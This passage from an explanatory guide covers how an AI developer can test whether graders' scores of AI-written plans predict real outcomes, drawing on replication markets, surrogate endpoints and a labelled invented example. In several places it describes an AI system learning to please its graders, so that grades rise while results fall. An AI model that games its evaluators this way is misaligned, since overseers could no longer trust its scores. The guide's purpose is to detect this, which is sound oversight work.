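By the usual test of statistical significance, ten of the market's top 12 findings replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. A reviewer of the study later suggested checking instead whether the new effect was close enough to the original, given the margin of error in both. By that criterion, six of the top 12 replicated, compared with nine of the bottom 12. Small original studies have wide margins of error, so a very different result can still count as close. Someone who chose the criterion after seeing the results could therefore have reported either that the market worked or that it ranked the findings backwards.

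### Carry out some of the low-graded plans

If the developer carries out only the plans its graders liked, range restriction will hide much of any skill the graders have. The developer therefore has to carry out some low-graded plans too, and should choose them at random, because staff would tend to pick the ones that looked better than their grades.

In the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces also trained an experimental group of pilots that included men who hadn't passed the qualifying examination (DuBois, 1947, *The Classification Program*). Thorndike couldn't have shown how much selection weakened the pilot test's correlation without data on these men.

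In the decision market, random selection also encouraged traders to bet according to their beliefs. They earned money only on findings that the team replicated. If the team had replicated only the findings with extreme prices, traders would have had little reason to bet on one they expected to end up with a middling price. The team therefore drew two of the 17 findings with middling prices at random and paid 8.5 tokens, instead of one, for each correct share in them. A 2-in-17 chance of 8.5 tokens is worth one token on average, so betting on these findings was worth as much as betting on any other.

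The same arithmetic works for checking graders. If a low-graded plan had a one-in-five chance of going ahead, its result should count five times, because it also represents four similar plans that nobody tried. Without this weighting, the correlation depends on which plans the developer happened to carry out. Prices in the decision market had a correlation of 0.505 with the outcomes, but the team had chosen findings with extreme prices, which strengthens a correlation. A rough adjustment for this gives a correlation of about 0.44 for all 41 findings.

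The developer should remove dangerous or illegal plans before the draw, and the results will then apply only to the plans that remain. The people carrying out the plans shouldn't see the grades, or they may put less effort into those they expect to fail. It is a bad sign if plans chosen in the draw never start, or if low-graded plans end early. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 26 experts, describes this problem at online platforms, where companies quickly stop experiments that are obviously going badly and so have less long-run evidence about bad changes than about good ones.

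### Decide how many plans to carry out

The number of plans depends on the weakest correlation the developer would still care about. Researchers often aim for 80% **power**, which means that if the true correlation is that strong, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. The number of plans they need is about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{z}\right)^2 + 3, \qquad z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

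Here z is the correlation r converted to a scale on which its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), however strong the correlation is. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to be significant, the true value has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

| True correlation | Plans needed | 95% interval if the study finds exactly that correlation |
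|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 782 | 0.03 to 0.17 |

These samples are large enough to show that grades contain some information, but too small to measure how much. They are also large enough only if the developer measures results on a scale. If it records only success or failure, and a fifth of plans succeed, a correlation of 0.3 with the underlying result shrinks to about 0.21, and the developer needs about 176 plans instead of 85.

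Overestimating the likely correlation can lead to choosing too small a sample. Using data from earlier projects, Holzmeister and colleagues expected a correlation of about 0.67, which would have given them a 91% chance of meeting their strict standard of significance (p below 0.005). The actual correlation was 0.505, with a p-value of 0.008, which narrowly missed that standard, so they call their evidence suggestive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.505 by the same standard, they would have needed about 46 replications, more than the number of findings in the market.

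With only 40 plans, a developer can reliably detect a correlation between grades and results only if it is about 0.43 or higher. Most graders' scores in grant review, publishing and venture capital correlated with results much more weakly than that, so failing to detect a correlation in 40 plans wouldn't show that the grades are useless.

### Test early indicators before relying on them

If plans take five years to produce results, a developer will want something it can measure after three months. Medical researchers call this a **surrogate**, and they have seen surrogates fail badly.

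Doctors once hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two drugs, encainide and flecainide, on 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, think the drugs probably did harm by slowing electrical signals in heart muscle that was short of blood. They also warn against applying the result to patients unlike those in the trial.

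*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives other examples, such as a fluoride treatment that made bones denser but increased fractures. Even if patients with denser bones usually have fewer fractures, a treatment that makes bones denser may not prevent them. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, therefore calls for evidence that patients with better indicators have better outcomes, and that treatments that improve the indicator more also improve the outcome more. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that agencies that decide which treatments to pay for give most weight to the second kind of evidence.

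For an AI developer, a round of training is like a treatment. The plans from one system that have good three-month figures may do well after five years, but the developer also needs to know whether training that raises the three-month figures raises the five-year results.

The standard for this evidence can be very high. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes a German health institute's rule, which is based on the correlation between treatments' effects on the indicator and their effects on the outcome. The institute considers an indicator highly reliable only if the whole 95% interval for that correlation is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. Under this rule, a developer who found a correlation of 0.95 would still need about 15 comparisons between versions of its system to show that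 its indicator was highly reliable.

US regulators have accepted much weaker evidence. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a finding that 67% of US cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012 relied on a surrogate. After about four and a half years, 86% of these drugs either had failed to show a survival gain or had unknown effects on survival.

Early indicators worked much better for a job training programme in Riverside, California. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) used data on welfare recipients randomly assigned to the programme or to a control group. The programme raised the average employment rate by 11.7 percentage points in the first six quarters, but by 6.4 points over nine years, so anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have greatly overestimated the nine-year effect.

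Athey and colleagues instead combined early employment, earnings and welfare payments into one prediction. They used data from three other Californian locations to measure how these figures from the first six quarters related to employment over nine years. They used that relationship to predict long-term employment for each person in Riverside, and compared the average predictions for participants and the control group. The estimated effect was 6.1 points, close to the true figure. With only one quarter of data, the estimate was 1.1 points.

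This method assumes that the programme affects long-term employment only through the early figures, and that the early figures predict long-term employment equally well in both places. Athey and colleagues could test both assumptions because they had all nine years of data. The first held up well with six quarters of early figures, and the second failed, but only by about one percentage point. A developer would also need some late results to run such tests.

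*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with those from 63 days in tests at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The 14-day data identified only 65% of the changes that the 63-day data supported. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are probably still worthwhile, because Netflix would need about 53% more of them to find as many good changes but could run up to four times as many. The 63-day outcome was an average that included the first 14 days, so it was easier to predict from early data than a separate result years later would be.

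Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects are rarely in opposite directions, but they knew of exceptions. In one, Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and pages full of adverts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. A system trained on the one-month figures would have learned to show people more clickbait.

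Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an early indicator may predict results for only one kind of change, and may stop predicting them when people try to improve the indicator directly. For example, engagement after seven days might predict engagement after 60 days until a company starts sending notifications every seven days. Training an AI system on an early indicator could make that indicator less reliable in the same way.

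Chance can also make an indicator look better than it is. If a developer uses the same plans to measure how training changed the indicator and the outcome, a batch that happens to contain better plans will raise both. Over many rounds of training, the two changes will seem related even if training had no effect. The developer can avoid this by splitting each batch at random and measuring the indicator in one half and the outcome in the other.

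### Weight graders by their record

Once results arrive, the developer can give more weight to graders whose marks predicted them. A grader's claim to expertise is a poor substitute for a track record. Holzmeister and colleagues asked forecasters how much they knew about each topic, and found no clear sign that they forecast more accurately on the topics they said they knew better.

A short record is mostly luck, however. Suppose ten graders have each marked 40 completed plans. The standard error of each grader's correlation with the results is about 0.16, so even if all ten were equally good, the best would seem about 0.25 better than average. The developer should therefore keep only part of the difference between a grader's correlation and the group's average:

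$$\text{share to keep} = \frac{\text{variance in true skill}}{\text{variance in true skill} + \text{variance from chance}}$$

If the graders' true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of the variance in measured correlations that reflects real differences between graders is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.027), or 27%. For a grader with a measured correlation of 0.50 in a group that averages 0.20, the best estimate of the true correlation is therefore about 0.28. If the weights change a lot from one batch to the next, the developer is probably rewarding luck.

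Equal weights are a reasonable starting point. In Holzmeister and colleagues' study, the plain average of the survey answers correlated with the outcomes almost as strongly as the market did (0.476 versus 0.505).

### Repeat the check after each round of training

Training changes the plans, so grades that predicted results before may not do so afterwards. After each round, the developer should mix new plans with some from the previous version, have graders mark them without knowing which version each came from, and carry out a random sample of both. It should then compare the average results of the two versions. The correlation between grades and results among the new plans alone may not show the harm done by training, as happened in the example of persuasive plans.

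The developer must not use the results of these checks for training. If the system learns from them, it may do well on the plans in the check without improving on others. The developer can still use results from other plans to train its graders.

If plans take five years, the system will have changed many times before the first results arrive. The developer can include some shorter plans of the same kind and limit how much it trains on grades in the meantime. It can also have a separate group of graders assess the new plans, and never use their marks in training. If this group sees no improvement while the usual graders' marks keep rising, the system has probably learned to please the usual graders.

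### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI system writes 200 plans for small businesses, each with a target to meet within two years. Three graders mark every plan and estimate its chance of success. The developer sorts the plans by average mark into four bands of 50, then carries out every plan in the top band and a random half of the plans in each other band. All the numbers in this example, including the results, are invented.

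| Band | Carried out | Succeeded | Success rate | Graders' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 50 | 20 | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 25 | 8 | 32% | 55% |
| Third | 25 | 6 | 24% | 40% |
| Bottom | 25 | 4 | 16% | 25% |

Each plan from the lower three bands counts twice. If all 200 plans had gone ahead, about 20 + 16 + 12 + 8 = 56 would have succeeded, or 28%. The correlation between band and success is about 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.36. The grades probably contain some information about which plans succeed, but perhaps very little.

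The graders were too optimistic, since their estimates averaged 47.5%. They also exaggerated the differences between plans. Their estimates fell by 45 points from the top band to the bottom, while the success rate fell by only 24. Dividing 24 by 45 gives 0.53, which is the weight their estimates deserve:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = 28\% + 0.53 \times (\text{stated estimate} - 47.5\%)$$

The correction changes an estimate of 70% to 40%. If every plan in a band had the band's average estimate, the correction would improve the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.19. Predicting 28% for every plan would score 0.20. The true weight could be anywhere from about 0.1 to almost 1, so the developer should re-estimate it as more results arrive.

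The grades are worth using to choose plans. The 50 plans with the highest grades produced 20 successes, while a random 50 would have produced about 14. If a success is worth $50,000, the six extra successes are worth $300,000, well above a grading cost of, say, $60,000. Even at the bottom of the 95% interval, the extra successes would be worth roughly as much as the grading cost.

Once early results arrive, the grades deserve less weight. Suppose sales after three months have a correlation of 0.45 with success, the grades have a correlation of 0.20 with success, and sales and grades have a correlation of 0.20 with each other. With sales and grades both measured in standard deviations, the best prediction of success gives sales a weight of 0.43 and grades 0.11, about a quarter as much.

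The developer now trains the system on the grades for one round and carries out 100 of its new plans, drawn at random. The graders' average estimate has risen to 65%, which the formula corrects to 37%. Two years later, 20 of the 100 plans have succeeded. The fall from 28% to 20% could be due to chance, but the gap between 37% and 20% is about two and a half times its standard error. Training has raised the grades without producing the improvement they implied. The developer should therefore not use the grades in further training until a new check shows that higher grades bring better results. It can still use them to choose among the old system's plans.
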